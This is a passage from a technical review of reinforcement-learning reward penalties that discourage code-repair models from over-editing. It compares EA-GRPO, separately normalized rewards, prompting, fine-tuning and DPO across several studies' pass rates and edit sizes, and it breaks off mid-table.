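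The example does not show that multiplication teaches models to fail. The correct one-line patch has the highest advantage in every column except the one with the gate closed, where it ties. A model that often samples such patches will learn to write more of them. After training, Olmo 3 7B completed more edits on code written by each of the four other models in the study, so the reversal did not prevent it from improving. The risk is greater when all of the model's correct patches for a task are large, because the group then contains no small correct patch to reinforce.

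### Why a small weight can have a large effect

In the open-gate column, the correct patches have similar advantages (0.60, 0.59 and 0.54) because of the failing patch. Its reward of 0 is so far below the others that it accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation, which makes the differences between the correct patches small. These advantages therefore don't show that β = 0.05 is too small to matter.

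Now suppose that the group contains only the three correct patches. Each reward is 1 − β × penalty, so the calculation is:

reward − average reward = −β × (penalty − average penalty)

standard deviation of the rewards = β × standard deviation of the penalties

advantage = −(penalty − average penalty) / standard deviation of the penalties

The coefficient β appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. With β = 0.05, the three rewards are 0.987, 0.979 and 0.960. With β = 0.25, they are 0.933, 0.897 and 0.801. The advantages are +1.00, +0.36 and −1.36 in both cases. The advantages of the smallest and largest patches differ by 2.37, compared with 0.06 when the group included the failing patch. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation would fail only if β were extremely small.

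Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewards in every group the same spread, unless they are all equal. A group in which every answer passes therefore pushes the model toward smaller edits about as strongly as a mixed group pushes it toward correct answers. Without a size penalty, a group in which every answer passes would have no effect. Such groups can make up a large part of the training. If each answer passes independently 91% of the time, all eight answers pass in about 47% of groups.

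An ablation by Ke and colleagues fits this account. They trained the 7B model on Python repairs with different values of α and β. The table gives the share of passing repairs that were no larger than the reference patch:

| Setting | Minimal share of passing repairs |
|---|---|
| No size penalty | 53% |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.05 | 90% |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.25 | 88% |
| α = 0, β = 0.05 | 90% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.2 | 94% |

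A maximum penalty of 5% raised the share from 53% to 90%, and a penalty five times as large did not raise it further. We would expect this with α = 0.8, because β can then affect the advantages only when exactly one of a group's eight answers fails. In groups without failures, β cancels, and in groups with two or more failures, the penalty is off.

In the table, the gate also appears to do little when β is small. Setting α to 0 applies the penalty to every correct answer in every group, yet the minimal share was still 90% and the pass rate was only half a point lower. Dividing by the standard deviation already weakens a small penalty in groups where some answers fail and strengthens it in groups where all pass, which is close to what the gate is designed to do. A gate matters more when β is large, because the penalty can then have a noticeable effect in mixed groups too. These comparisons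 come from one model and one test set, and they don't separate the cancellation from other effects of changing β.

The weight doesn't cancel when the advantage is only the reward minus the group average, as Zhu and colleagues describe it. Halving their weight on excess distance would halve the advantages in a group where every answer passes. If EA-GRPO used the same calculation, β = 0.05 would be a weak penalty, and the three correct patches would have advantages of only 0.011, 0.004 and −0.015.

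The constant 0.33 in the multiplied reward doesn't cancel exactly, because it changes the curve's shape as well as its scale. In a group of only the three correct patches, the four-line patch has an advantage of −0.35. Reducing the constant to 0.033 raises this to +0.30, so the update would favor the patch instead of discouraging it.

### Small differences and extreme rewrites

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how much patch sizes differ. Suppose all eight answers in an EA-GRPO group pass, seven change one line and the eighth changes two. The eighth answer has an advantage of −2.65. If it changed 200 lines instead, its advantage would still be −2.65, because when only one answer differs from the rest, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the difference. The update therefore penalizes one extra line, which a reviewer would barely notice, as heavily as 199 extra lines.

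An extreme rewrite can nearly erase the differences between the other answers' advantages. If three correct answers change 1, 2 and 3 lines, EA-GRPO gives them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding a correct answer that changes 200 lines changes these to +0.59, +0.58 and +0.56. The model learns to avoid the rewrite but learns almost nothing about which of the three small repairs is best. The sigmoid doesn't prevent this, because EA-GRPO applies it only after dividing by the standard deviation of the edit costs, which the rewrite has inflated.

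The multiplied reward works better for this group. With the same 30-character lines and one-line developer edit, the four answers earn 0.75, 0.51, 0.34 and almost 0. Because the similarity reward can't fall below 0, the rewrite can't widen the range of rewards much further, and the rewards for the three small repairs remain clearly different. Subtraction has a similar limit when it uses token distance, which cannot exceed 1.

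### Normalizing each term separately

Zhan and colleagues noticed the cancellation in their own reward, which adds two terms:

reward = (1 − λ) × test result + λ × F1

The test result is 1 or 0. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the edit targets the bug, and it is higher when the model repairs every fault and changes few unneeded lines. If every answer in a group passes, or every answer fails, ordinary GRPO divides out the weight λ and uses only the differences in F1. The size of λ therefore matters only in groups with both passes and failures.

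To avoid this, they use GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), a method that a team at NVIDIA developed for training with several rewards. It standardizes each term within the group before adding them:

advantage = (1 − λ) × standardized test result + λ × standardized F1

A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch, which contains many groups. The weights multiply terms that are already on the same scale, so in a mixed group λ directly sets how much F1 counts relative to the tests.

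The weight still has to be small enough that failing answers don't overtake passing ones. Zhan and colleagues give a bound for groups of G answers:

λ < 2 / (2 + √(2G))

The bound follows from two worst cases. After standardization, the gap between a passing and a failing test result is smallest when half of the group passes, where it equals 2. The gap between two answers on the other term is largest, at √(2G), when those two are at opposite extremes and all the others are at the average. A passing answer is certain to stay ahead of a failing one if (1 − λ) × 2 > λ × √(2G), and solving for λ gives the bound.

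Zhan and colleagues set λ to 1/3 and use groups of six, for which the bound is 0.37. For groups of eight, which Ke and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues use, the same weight would equal the bound. For groups of 16, which Zhu and colleagues use in their main experiments, the bound falls to 0.26. Above the bound, the formula no longer rules out a failing answer scoring higher than a passing one, though this won't necessarily happen often.

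The bound doesn't depend on what the second term measures, so it would also hold for a plain size penalty. Zhan and colleagues did not train with that combination, but we can apply it to the four patches from the example by replacing F1 with the negative of the edit cost and keeping λ at 1/3. Before the final rescaling, the correct patches then have advantages of 0.64, 0.42 and −0.17, and the failing patch has −0.90. The 12-line patch has a lower advantage because of its size, but it is still well above the failing patch, even though the penalty applies to every answer.

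Separate normalization also weakens the size penalty when every answer passes. The standardized test result is then 0, which leaves only λ times the standardized size term. For the three correct patches alone, this gives 0.33, 0.12 and −0.45, a third of what ordinary GRPO would give. Zhan and colleagues state that the advantage in this case equals the standardized F1 score regardless of λ, but that doesn't follow from the weights as they present them. The final rescaling divides the whole batch by one number, so it cannot remove λ from some groups while keeping it in others. Both readings rank the answers within the group the same way, but they differ in how strongly training favors smaller edits.

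## Does penalizing large edits lower the share of tasks solved?

Adding a size penalty to the test reward has changed the pass rate on single-function bugs by less than five percentage points in either direction, while making repairs much smaller. Ke and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't harm correctness, while Zhan and colleagues, who trained newer models with the same penalty, conclude that it reduces the number of tasks solved. Most of the differences they report are small enough to be due to chance. A drop is more plausible with strong penalties. It is also more plausible when users sample several answers per task, because a penalized model may keep giving the same answer.

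### EA-GRPO against training on tests alone

Both teams compared ordinary GRPO, with test results as the only reward, against EA-GRPO, which penalizes the larger correct edits when most of the sampled answers to a task pass. Each comparison used the same data and training settings for both methods. Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models separately on Python and Verilog. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models on 5,274 Python programs with single-line bugs and tested them on 1,205 others. The table gives the ordinary pass rate, pass@1.

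| Model and language | Untrained | Tests only | With size penalty | Effect of penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues, 3B, Python | 53.78% | 80.52% | 79.05% | −1.47 |
| Ke and colleagues, 7B, Python | 86.28% | 89.82% | 91.19% | +1.37 |
| Ke and colleagues, 3B, Verilog | 45.91% | 47.90% | 52.64% | +4.74 |
| Ke and colleagues, 7B, Verilog | 57.36% | 68.37% | 68.66% | +0.29 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 4B, Python | 36.5% | 55.1% | 53.3% | −1.8 |
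| Zhan and colleagues, 9B, Python | 41.2% | 63.9% | 59.3% | −4.6 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 27B, Python | 72.9% | 76.3% | 77.3% | +1.0 |

The penalty raised the pass rate in four comparisons and lowered it in three, with an average effect close to zero. It had a much larger effect on edit size. In the Python experiments by Ke and colleagues, fix_1@1, the share of answers that pass and are no larger than the reference patch, rose from 34.27% to 67.96% for the 3B model and from 47.44% to 81.62% for the 7B model. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the average edit shrank from 13.8 lines to 3.7 for the 4B model, from 11.9 to 3.5 for the 9B model and from 7.9 to 2.7 for the 27B model. The 9B model had the largest drop in pass rate, 4.6 points, while its edits became 70% smaller.

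Several of the differences in pass rate amount to very few tasks. The Python test set that Ke and colleagues used has 164 bugs, so a difference of 1.4 or 1.5 points is two or three bugs. They sampled 20 answers for each bug, which reduces sampling noise, but they report only one training run per method. Retraining with a different random seed could easily produce a difference this large.

Zhan and colleagues used a larger test set, which gives more precise results, but they sampled only one answer per task. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the difference between their pass rates has a standard error of about 2 points. The changes at 4B and 27B are within one standard error, and the change at 9B is more than two. Pass rates also vary between training runs. When the researchers trained their own method three times at 9B, its pass rate had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.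 If the two methods in the table vary as much, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so the loss at 9B is suggestive but not conclusive.

Other differences between the two sets of experiments could also affect the results. In the later experiments, the models reasoned for up to 4,096 tokens before answering, and the prompt asked for minimal edits in every run, including those that trained on tests alone. Zhan and colleagues also took their penalty settings from the earlier work on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which passed 86% of its Python test set before training, while their 4B and 9B models started at 36.5% and 41.2%. Ke and colleagues warn that the best settings depend on the difficulty of the data, so different settings might have reduced the later models' share of tasks solved by less.

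The penalty helped in another experiment by Ke and colleagues, who trained models on Python and tested them on Verilog. After training on Python tests alone, the pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.12% to 48.81%, but with the size penalty it remained stable. This may be because a model that learned to solve Python problems from scratch can't do the same in a language it knows less well, while the skill of finding and correcting small errors transfers better.

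### Does a weak link between size and correctness explain the losses?

Zhan and colleagues blame the losses on a weak correlation between making a smaller edit and passing the tests. Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each training task from the 4B and 9B models. The correlation, averaged over tasks, was 0.13 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model, so edit size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in whether an answer passes. They argue that a reward for small edits therefore gives the model little information about correctness and can make training unstable.

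However, the correlation is weak but positive, so smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass. Based on this correlation alone, a penalty on large edits should slightly raise the share of tasks solved or leave it unchanged.

This correlation is also less relevant to EA-GRPO because it compares passing answers with failing ones, while EA-GRPO uses size only to rank the passing answers. EA-GRPO's pass rate depends on whether favoring the smaller of two correct repairs on one task makes the model better or worse at other tasks, which the correlation doesn't measure.

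The results at different model sizes don't fit the explanation well either. The 4B and 9B models had nearly identical correlations, but the 9B model lost more than twice as many points. At 27B, the penalized model passed slightly more tasks than the model trained on tests alone. Zhan and colleagues did not measure the correlation at 27B. It may be stronger there, which would support the explanation, but nothing in the available figures suggests that it is.

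The reward ablation offers some support for the idea that a reward should track correctness. The 4B model's pass rate was 57.2% when a term for the share of bugs repaired was added to its test reward, and 52.3% when a term for edit precision was added instead. The first term is closely correlated with passing the tests and the second with making small edits.

Another explanation is that some models can solve certain tasks only by rewriting the function. A model that can't find an error may still know how to write the function from scratch, and a size penalty discourages that. A stronger model would depend less on rewriting, which fits the small gains for the 27B model and for the 7B model on Python, the two models with the highest pass rates before training. The explanation doesn't fit the 3B model on Verilog, which was weak before training and gained the most from the penalty. Seven comparisons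 are too few to tell whether the explanation is right.

### Fewer tasks solved in ten attempts

The ordinary pass rate measures success when the user samples one answer. Some systems sample many answers and use tests to choose among them. For these systems, pass@10, the estimated chance that at least one of ten answers passes, is more informative. In one of the experiments by Ke and colleagues, with the 3B model on Python, the penalty looks worse by pass@10 than by the ordinary pass rate.

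| 3B model, Python | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Gain from ten attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.78% | 86.48% | 32.70 |
| Tests only | 80.52% | 88.43% | 7.91 |
| With size penalty | 79.05% | 81.09% | 2.04 |

With one attempt per bug, the model trained on tests alone and the model trained with the edit penalty solve a similar number of the 164 bugs. With ten attempts, the penalized model solves about 12 fewer than the model trained on tests alone and about nine fewer than the untrained model. The penalized model solves most bugs either on nearly every attempt or on almost none.

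Less varied answers could explain this. If a model gives nearly the same answer ten times, the last nine attempts add little. Reinforcement learning on tests already narrows a model's answers, as the smaller gain in the second row suggests. A size penalty may narrow them further, because there are many ways to rewrite a function but often only one smallest repair. Even when every answer in a group passes, the penalty still makes the smallest one more likely. If the model then misidentifies the faulty line in another program, it may make the same wrong edit in every attempt. A model that sometimes rewrites the function could remove the bug without having found it.

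In one of Zhan and colleagues' 4B training runs, which used their own reward for precise edits, about a third of the groups consisted of six identical passing repairs. They don't report this share for a model trained on tests alone, so we can't tell how much of the similarity between answers came from the reward for precision and how much from easy tasks.

The loss doesn't appear in the other experiments by Ke and colleagues. For the 7B model on Python, pass@10 was 93.22% with the penalty and 91.93% without it. On Verilog, the 3B model scored 69.93% with the penalty and 65.44% without it, and the two 7B models were almost level. The researchers did not measure how varied the answers were, so lost diversity is only a plausible explanation for the one loss.

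### How strong can the penalty be?

For the 7B model on Python, Ke and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β and the threshold α that a group's pass rate must reach before the penalty applies.

| Setting | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Passing and minimal (fix_1@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.82% | 91.70% | 47.44% |
| α = 0, β = 0.05 | 90.73% | 92.66% | 81.74% |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.05 | 91.19% | 92.90% | 81.62% |
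| α = 0.8, β = 0.25 | 88.78% | 91.22% | 77.93% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.2 | 85.06% | 85.36% | 80.27% |

With β at 0.05, the pass rate was slightly higher than without a penalty, whether the threshold was 0.8 or 0. Raising β to 0.25 with the threshold at 0.8 lowered the pass rate by 2.4 points, and fix_1@1 also fell. A medium threshold with a large coefficient had the lowest pass rate, 85.06%, which was below the untrained model's 86.28%. But about 94% of the passing repairs under that setting were minimal, the highest share for any setting.

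A large coefficient β can hurt because it removes the credit a larger repair gets for being correct. Suppose that seven of eight answers pass, six with edits of the same size and one with a larger edit. With β = 0.05, the larger repair earns 0.95 and the group's average is 0.85, so the update still makes that repair more likely. With β = 0.25, its reward and the group's average are both about 0.77, so its advantage is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it.

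The worst setting also resembles the 3B result. Its pass@5 is only 0.3 points above its pass@1, versus about 2 points for the other settings, so extra attempts solved almost no additional tasks. This is consistent with a loss of diversity under a strong penalty. However, the gap between pass@5 and pass@1 did not shrink when β rose to 0.25 with the threshold at 0.8, perhaps because the penalty then applied to fewer groups.

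Ke and colleagues interpret the ablation as evidence against a low threshold, which they say penalizes every correct answer and leads the model to neglect correctness. The table doesn't support that for a small β, where removing the threshold altogether lowered the share of bugs fixed by only half a point compared with α = 0.8. They tested α = 0.5 only with β = 0.2, so we can't tell whether the threshold, the coefficient or the combination caused the loss. Each setting was also run only once, on 164 bugs, so the largest drop, 4.8 points below training without a penalty, is about eight bugs. The safest conclusion is that a small β was enough to shrink the edits, and that the two larger values didn't produce more correct, minimal repairs.

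### Can a reward for small edits teach repair by itself?

The penalty had a larger advantage in an ablation by Zhu and colleagues. They trained the 4B Qwen3 model with different rewards and tested it on 400 programs containing types of bugs absent from training.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
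| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The model solved about 19 more programs when trained with the combined reward than with the correctness reward alone. With the reward labeled "edit only", it solved 16 more than with correctness alone, which might suggest that a model can learn to repair code without feedback on whether its repairs work.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result largely to their dataset of injected bugs, where every broken program has a correct version close to it. A model that stays close to the original is therefore searching near a correct answer. The original program would be a much poorer guide to the answer in a dataset of feature requests.

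That explanation is incomplete, because returning the broken program unchanged gives a token distance of zero, which is less than the reference patch's distance. If the reward were only the negative excess edit distance, doing this would earn the highest possible reward on every task, and a model that learned to do it would pass none of them. The model's pass rate of 77.5% suggests that something in the training still discouraged failure.

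The most likely candidate is the fixed reward of −0.2 for failed repairs. If the edit-only version removed the 0.1 bonus for passing but kept this score, a passing repair would still earn more than a failure unless its excess distance was above 0.2. In the combined reward, that limit is 0.3. The two rewards would then be almost the same, which would explain why they produced such similar models. If so, the ablation shows that the bonus mattered little, not that edit size can replace the tests.

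Comparing the combined reward with correctness alone gives more useful evidence, but a gain of 4.7 points could still be chance, because with 400 programs the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. This comparison and those between EA-GRPO and ordinary GRPO all used bugs with small, known repairs.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their penalized models on real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java, which was absent from the training. They used only bugs that developers had fixed within a single method. After training, the pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0% for the 4B model and from 14.9% to 14.5% for the 14B model. The average patch shrank from 51.9 token edits to 35.3 for the 4B model and from 40.3 to 34.5 for the 14B model. The penalty therefore did little to reduce the pass rate. But the researchers didn't compare these models with one trained on tests alone, so we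 don't know whether that kind of training would have solved more of the bugs.

### Requested changes to Rust functions

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B with their multiplied reward on a broader set of tasks, including new behavior and refactoring as well as repairs. All 355 training tasks involved functions written by Qwen3.5, and the evaluation used functions from five different models. The table compares Olmo 3 7B before and after training. Relative edit size runs from 0 for the smallest edit that any of seven models and variants made on a task to 1 for the largest.

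| Author of the code | Tasks | Relative edit size, before → after | Passes all tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 603 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 16.92% → 19.07% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 456 | 0.54 → 0.22 | 16.23% → 18.42% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 79 | 0.47 → 0.21 | 24.05% → 20.25% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 225 | 0.51 → 0.24 | 20.00% → 25.33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 518 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 12.36% → 20.85% |

The number of tasks Olmo 3 7B solved rose from 304 to 380 out of 1,881, or from 16.2% to 20.2%. More than half of this gain, 44 tasks, came from code written by Haiku.

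The pass rate fell only on the model's own code, from 24.05% to 20.25%. Zhong and colleagues say this was to be expected, because they trained the model to edit code by others and it already made smaller edits to its own. But the number of solved tasks fell only from 19 to 16, which could easily be chance and needs no special explanation.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to solve more tasks while making smaller edits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the size penalty, because the comparison is with the untrained model. Training on the execution score alone might have raised the pass rate by as much or more.

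Much of the reduction in edit size also came from tasks that at least one version of the model failed. On code by Qwen3.5, the average edit shrank from 413 characters to 233 over all tasks, but only from 93 to 74 on tasks that both versions solved. On code by Olmo 3.1, the average edit on tasks that both versions solved grew slightly, from 94 characters to 96, although the relative size still fell.

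### When the correct change is large

A size penalty is most likely to help when the correct program is close to the original, as it is in all of the repair experiments above. Zhan and colleagues used single-line bugs, and every reference patch in Zhu and colleagues' main benchmark changes at most two lines. For such tasks, the penalty directs the model's search toward small edits, which include the correct fix. A short edit also gives the model fewer lines in which to introduce a new error.

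The penalty can also provide a training signal on tasks the model has already solved. Zhan and colleagues applied different rewards to the answers from one of their 4B training runs. With the test reward, every answer got the same score in 65% of groups, so those groups provided no training signal. With EA-GRPO's penalty, this happened in 48% of groups. Practice at finding the smallest repair may also help a model learn to locate faults. Ke and colleagues report that their penalized model paid more attention to the faulty lines than the model trained on tests alone, but they show this for only one program.

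The same preference should make it harder to solve tasks that require a large change. Adding a feature may require new functions, and renaming a type may require edits everywhere the old name appears. The harm would depend on the penalty's form. A penalty on the raw number of changed lines would reduce the reward for every complete solution. EA-GRPO would do less direct harm, because at β = 0.05 it removes at most 5% of a correct answer's reward.

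Subtracting the reference patch's size helps only if other correct solutions are about as long. Suppose a developer adds a feature to a 100-token function with 100 new tokens, for a token distance of 0.5. A model adds the same feature with 400 new tokens and keeps the original code, for a distance of 0.8. Under the formula Zhu and colleagues use, the excess of 0.3 reduces the model's reward to −0.2, the same as for a failure. The longer version may be needlessly complicated, or it may handle cases the developer's version misses.

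A penalty that never applies to large tasks during training could still affect performance on them, because a model may carry the habit of making small edits from one kind of task to another. An experiment by Zhan and colleagues suggests that this happens. They added 1,055 correct programs to the training data and penalized changed lines only on those, while broken programs kept the ordinary test reward. The pass rate on broken programs was lower than after training on tests alone, at 50.6% instead of 55.1% for the 4B model and 61.3% instead of 63.9% for the 9B model. The models' edits to broken programs were also much shorter, at 3.8 lines instead of 13.8 for the 4B model.

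There is little direct evidence on large changes. Zhu and colleagues excluded refactoring and new features from their study. The pull requests that Zhong and colleagues collected include both, but the tasks that Olmo 3 7B solved both before and after training needed only small edits. For example, when the code for those tasks came from Qwen3.5, the trained model changed an average of 2.6 lines. A proper test would compare training that penalizes large edits with training that rewards only passing tests, on tasks whose reference patches are dozens of lines long, and report pass rates separately for small and large changes.

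## Is a reward penalty better than an instruction or training on small patches?

On small open models, a reward penalty has reduced over-editing more reliably than an instruction in the prompt, and has damaged general coding ability less than training on examples of small patches. The advantage over an instruction is less clear for large models, which often make much smaller edits when the prompt asks for them. An instruction also takes almost no effort to try, while a penalty requires access to the model's weights and a training run. Zhu and colleagues needed about three hours on eight A100 GPUs to run 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a 4B model.

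### Asking the model to preserve the code

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to a prompt that ended with "Fix and complete my function". They ran both versions on the same 400 injected bugs in 50 settings, each a frontier model with or without extended reasoning.

The clause reduced excess edit distance in every setting, lowering the average from 0.195 to 0.131. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 81.5% to 83.7% (95% confidence interval for the gain 1.5 to 3.1), and it rose in 40 of the 50 settings. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%.

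The effect varied widely between models. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 nearly halved its excess, from 0.299 to 0.159. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 had little room to improve and went from 0.070 to 0.056. GPT-5.4, also without extended reasoning, fell only from 0.327 to 0.285, still about five times the excess of Opus.

Zhu and colleagues think that a plain request leads models to deliver robust code, and that the clause corrects this by presenting the existing program as something to keep. The higher pass rate fits their account. It probably also reflects the benchmark's small bugs, since staying close to the original program helps a prompted model for the same reason it helps a penalized one.

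The wording of the instruction matters too. The researchers tried several versions on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, without any training:

| Instruction | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Write the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

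The pass rates differ by nine programs at most, which could be chance, but the differences in excess are large. Asking for the smallest possible patch removed 72% of the excess, compared with 40% for the clause in the main experiment. The average for frontier models may therefore understate what an instruction can do. The three-line limit gave the smallest edits, but it suits this benchmark unusually well because no reference patch changes more than two lines. On a task that needs ten lines, the limit would rule out a complete repair.

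### Where an instruction does less

Ke and colleagues got mixed results from a similar instruction, "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code." It lowered GPT-4's pass rate on Verilog from 69.5% to 56.0%. They cite this drop as a reason to train models instead of prompting them.

The same instruction also raised the share of GPT-4's answers that passed and were no larger than the reference patch from 2.3% to 22.1%. With GPT-4, the instruction would therefore help users who want a small repair but hurt those who would accept any working repair. Gemini 2.0 Flash's pass rate on Verilog rose from 56.7% to 68.0%, and its share of minimal correct repairs rose from 19.1% to 42.3%. On Python, neither model lost accuracy. The large drop therefore occurred only with one older model in one language, and it doesn't show that asking for small edits generally lowers accuracy.

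Ke and colleagues tried both the instruction and EA-GRPO on the smaller models in the same study, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows the share of answers that were minimal correct repairs.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Untrained | Untrained, with instruction | Trained with size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 33.7% | 32.1% | 68.0% |
| 7B, Python | 60.7% | 66.5% | 81.6% |
| 3B, Verilog | 34.1% | 34.2% | 37.4% |
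| 7B, Verilog | 36.7% | 38.0% | 68.1% |

The instruction added at most 6 points, while training with the penalty added between 3 and 34. Part of the gain from training came from learning to repair more bugs, especially for the 3B model on Python. The effect on precision is clearer for the 7B model on Verilog, where 64% of passing repairs were minimal without the instruction, 67% with it and 99% after training.

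Zhu and colleagues found that their clause consistently reduced excess edits in Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5B to 32B, so even small models can respond to such instructions. This is compatible with the earlier results, because an instruction can shorten a 20-line rewrite to five lines, which lowers the average excess, and still leave the repair longer than a one-line reference patch.

Zhong and colleagues tried a much longer instruction on Olmo 3 7B, which they also trained with their multiplied reward. The instruction had ten guidelines for editing Rust functions, including keeping the existing control flow, names and error handling, and checking before answering that every changed line was necessary. Relative edit size again runs from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

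| Author of the code | Relative edit size: untrained / strict prompt / trained | Tasks solved: untrained / strict prompt / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.20 | 102 / 74 / 115 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.22 | 74 / 75 / 84 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.47 / 0.51 / 0.21 | 19 / 10 / 16 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.51 / 0.49 / 0.24 | 45 / 48 / 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 / 0.52 / 0.15 | 64 / 100 / 108 |

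The strict prompt barely changed the size of the edits overall, and on code by two of the five authors it made them larger. The model solved 307 tasks with the strict prompt and 304 without it, but it solved 28 fewer on Qwen3.5's code and 36 more on Haiku's. Failed attempts don't explain the small overall effect on size, because among tasks the model solved with both prompts, the strict prompt led to larger edits on code by four of the five authors.

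Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering can't achieve what their training did. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one strict prompt and one 7B model, which they chose because it made the largest edits. The kind of task may also explain part of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' results. Zhong and colleagues' tasks include requests for new behavior, so the model has to work out which changes are necessary. If it misjudges that, an instruction to change only what is necessary won't help much. In one case, the developer's change added a single branch to a `match` statement, and the untrained model also invented a type definition that didn't compile.

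### Does a penalty add anything to an instruction?

A developer can use a reward penalty and an instruction together. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the prompt asked for minimal edits in every run. Their 4B model still changed about 14 lines per single-line bug after training with a reward based on tests alone, but fewer than four after training with EA-GRPO's penalty.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they had processed the request. Zhan and colleagues compared the wording of models trained with different rewards and found that "only fix" and "make minimal" were among the phrases most distinctive of the model rewarded on tests alone. That model still made large edits, even though its reasoning repeated the instruction. The researchers did not run the same models without the instruction, so its separate effect is unknown.

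### Training on examples of small patches

A developer can also teach small edits without reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compared three such methods with reinforcement learning on their penalized reward, using the same 4B Qwen3 model:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers, in this case the reference patches.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the best of its own answers. The researchers sampled eight per task, discarded those that failed the tests and kept the three with the smallest edits.
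- Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each pair, the researchers preferred the passing answer with the smallest edit to the passing answer with the largest.

They trained on 4,141 programs, each with one to ten injected errors. They tested each model on 400 programs with familiar kinds of error and 400 with errors of 20 kinds that were absent from training, such as swapping `any` with `all` or `break` with `continue`. They also measured general coding ability on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

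| Method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, unseen bugs | Excess distance, unseen bugs | LiveCodeBench change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning was the best method on familiar bugs and by far the worst on unseen ones. The model apparently learned to reverse the particular errors in its training data rather than to find errors in general. Its excellent average excess distance covers only the repairs that passed, which were fewer than half.

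The other three methods solved nearly the same number of programs with unseen bugs, differing by at most three. Reinforcement learning produced about half as much excess editing as the other two, even though all three used the same two criteria, passing the tests and making small edits.

A likely reason is that the original model wrote all the answers for rejection sampling and DPO. If its eight answers to a task all change too much code, training on the smallest one still teaches the model to over-edit. Reinforcement learning samples new answers as the model improves, so once the edits start to shrink, the reward can favor smaller ones that the original model rarely wrote.

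Reinforcement learning also used 16 answers per task instead of eight, but this doesn't explain its advantage. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the number to eight, the pass rate was 76.3% and the excess was 0.030. With four answers, the figures were 75.5% and 0.046.

The losses on LiveCodeBench are harder to interpret. The researchers relate them to earlier findings that supervised training on narrow data makes models forget more than reinforcement learning does. But the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, was also ten times higher for the other three methods than for reinforcement learning. The researchers did not fully search for the best settings, so gentler fine-tuning might have preserved more of the model's ability.

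### How stable is the ranking?

The ranking of the methods depends partly on the data. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one error per program in both training and testing, and this time included the untrained model.

| Method | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | −0.001 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 75.8% | 0.061 |
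| DPO | 64.0% | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 0.024 |

In this experiment, DPO made smaller edits than reinforcement learning, but its pass rate was 11 percentage points lower. In the main experiment, DPO had solved as many tasks as reinforcement learning but with larger edits. Reinforcement learning balanced pass rate and edit size well in both experiments. Its pass rate here was less than a point above the untrained model's, so it taught the model almost nothing except to make smaller edits.

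A variant of DPO did no better. The researchers trained the 4B model with the preference-learning method from AdaPatcher, an earlier repair system. This method adds a term to stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely during training. On the main experiment's unseen bugs, the model passed 71.8% of tasks with an excess of 0.064, worse than reinforcement learning on both measures. The researchers did not test the rest of AdaPatcher, which uses records of the program's execution to locate the bug.

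A second comparison, by Zhan and colleagues, used newer models and EA-GRPO as the size penalty. They also tested RECAP, which trains a separate model to shorten the first model's patches.

| Method | 4B: pass@1 | 4B: lines changed | 9B: pass@1 | 9B: lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.5% | 15.3 | 41.2% | 13.7 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 41.2% | 10.2 | 47.9% | 7.2 |
| DPO | 51.5% | 8.7 | 56.6% | 7.3 |
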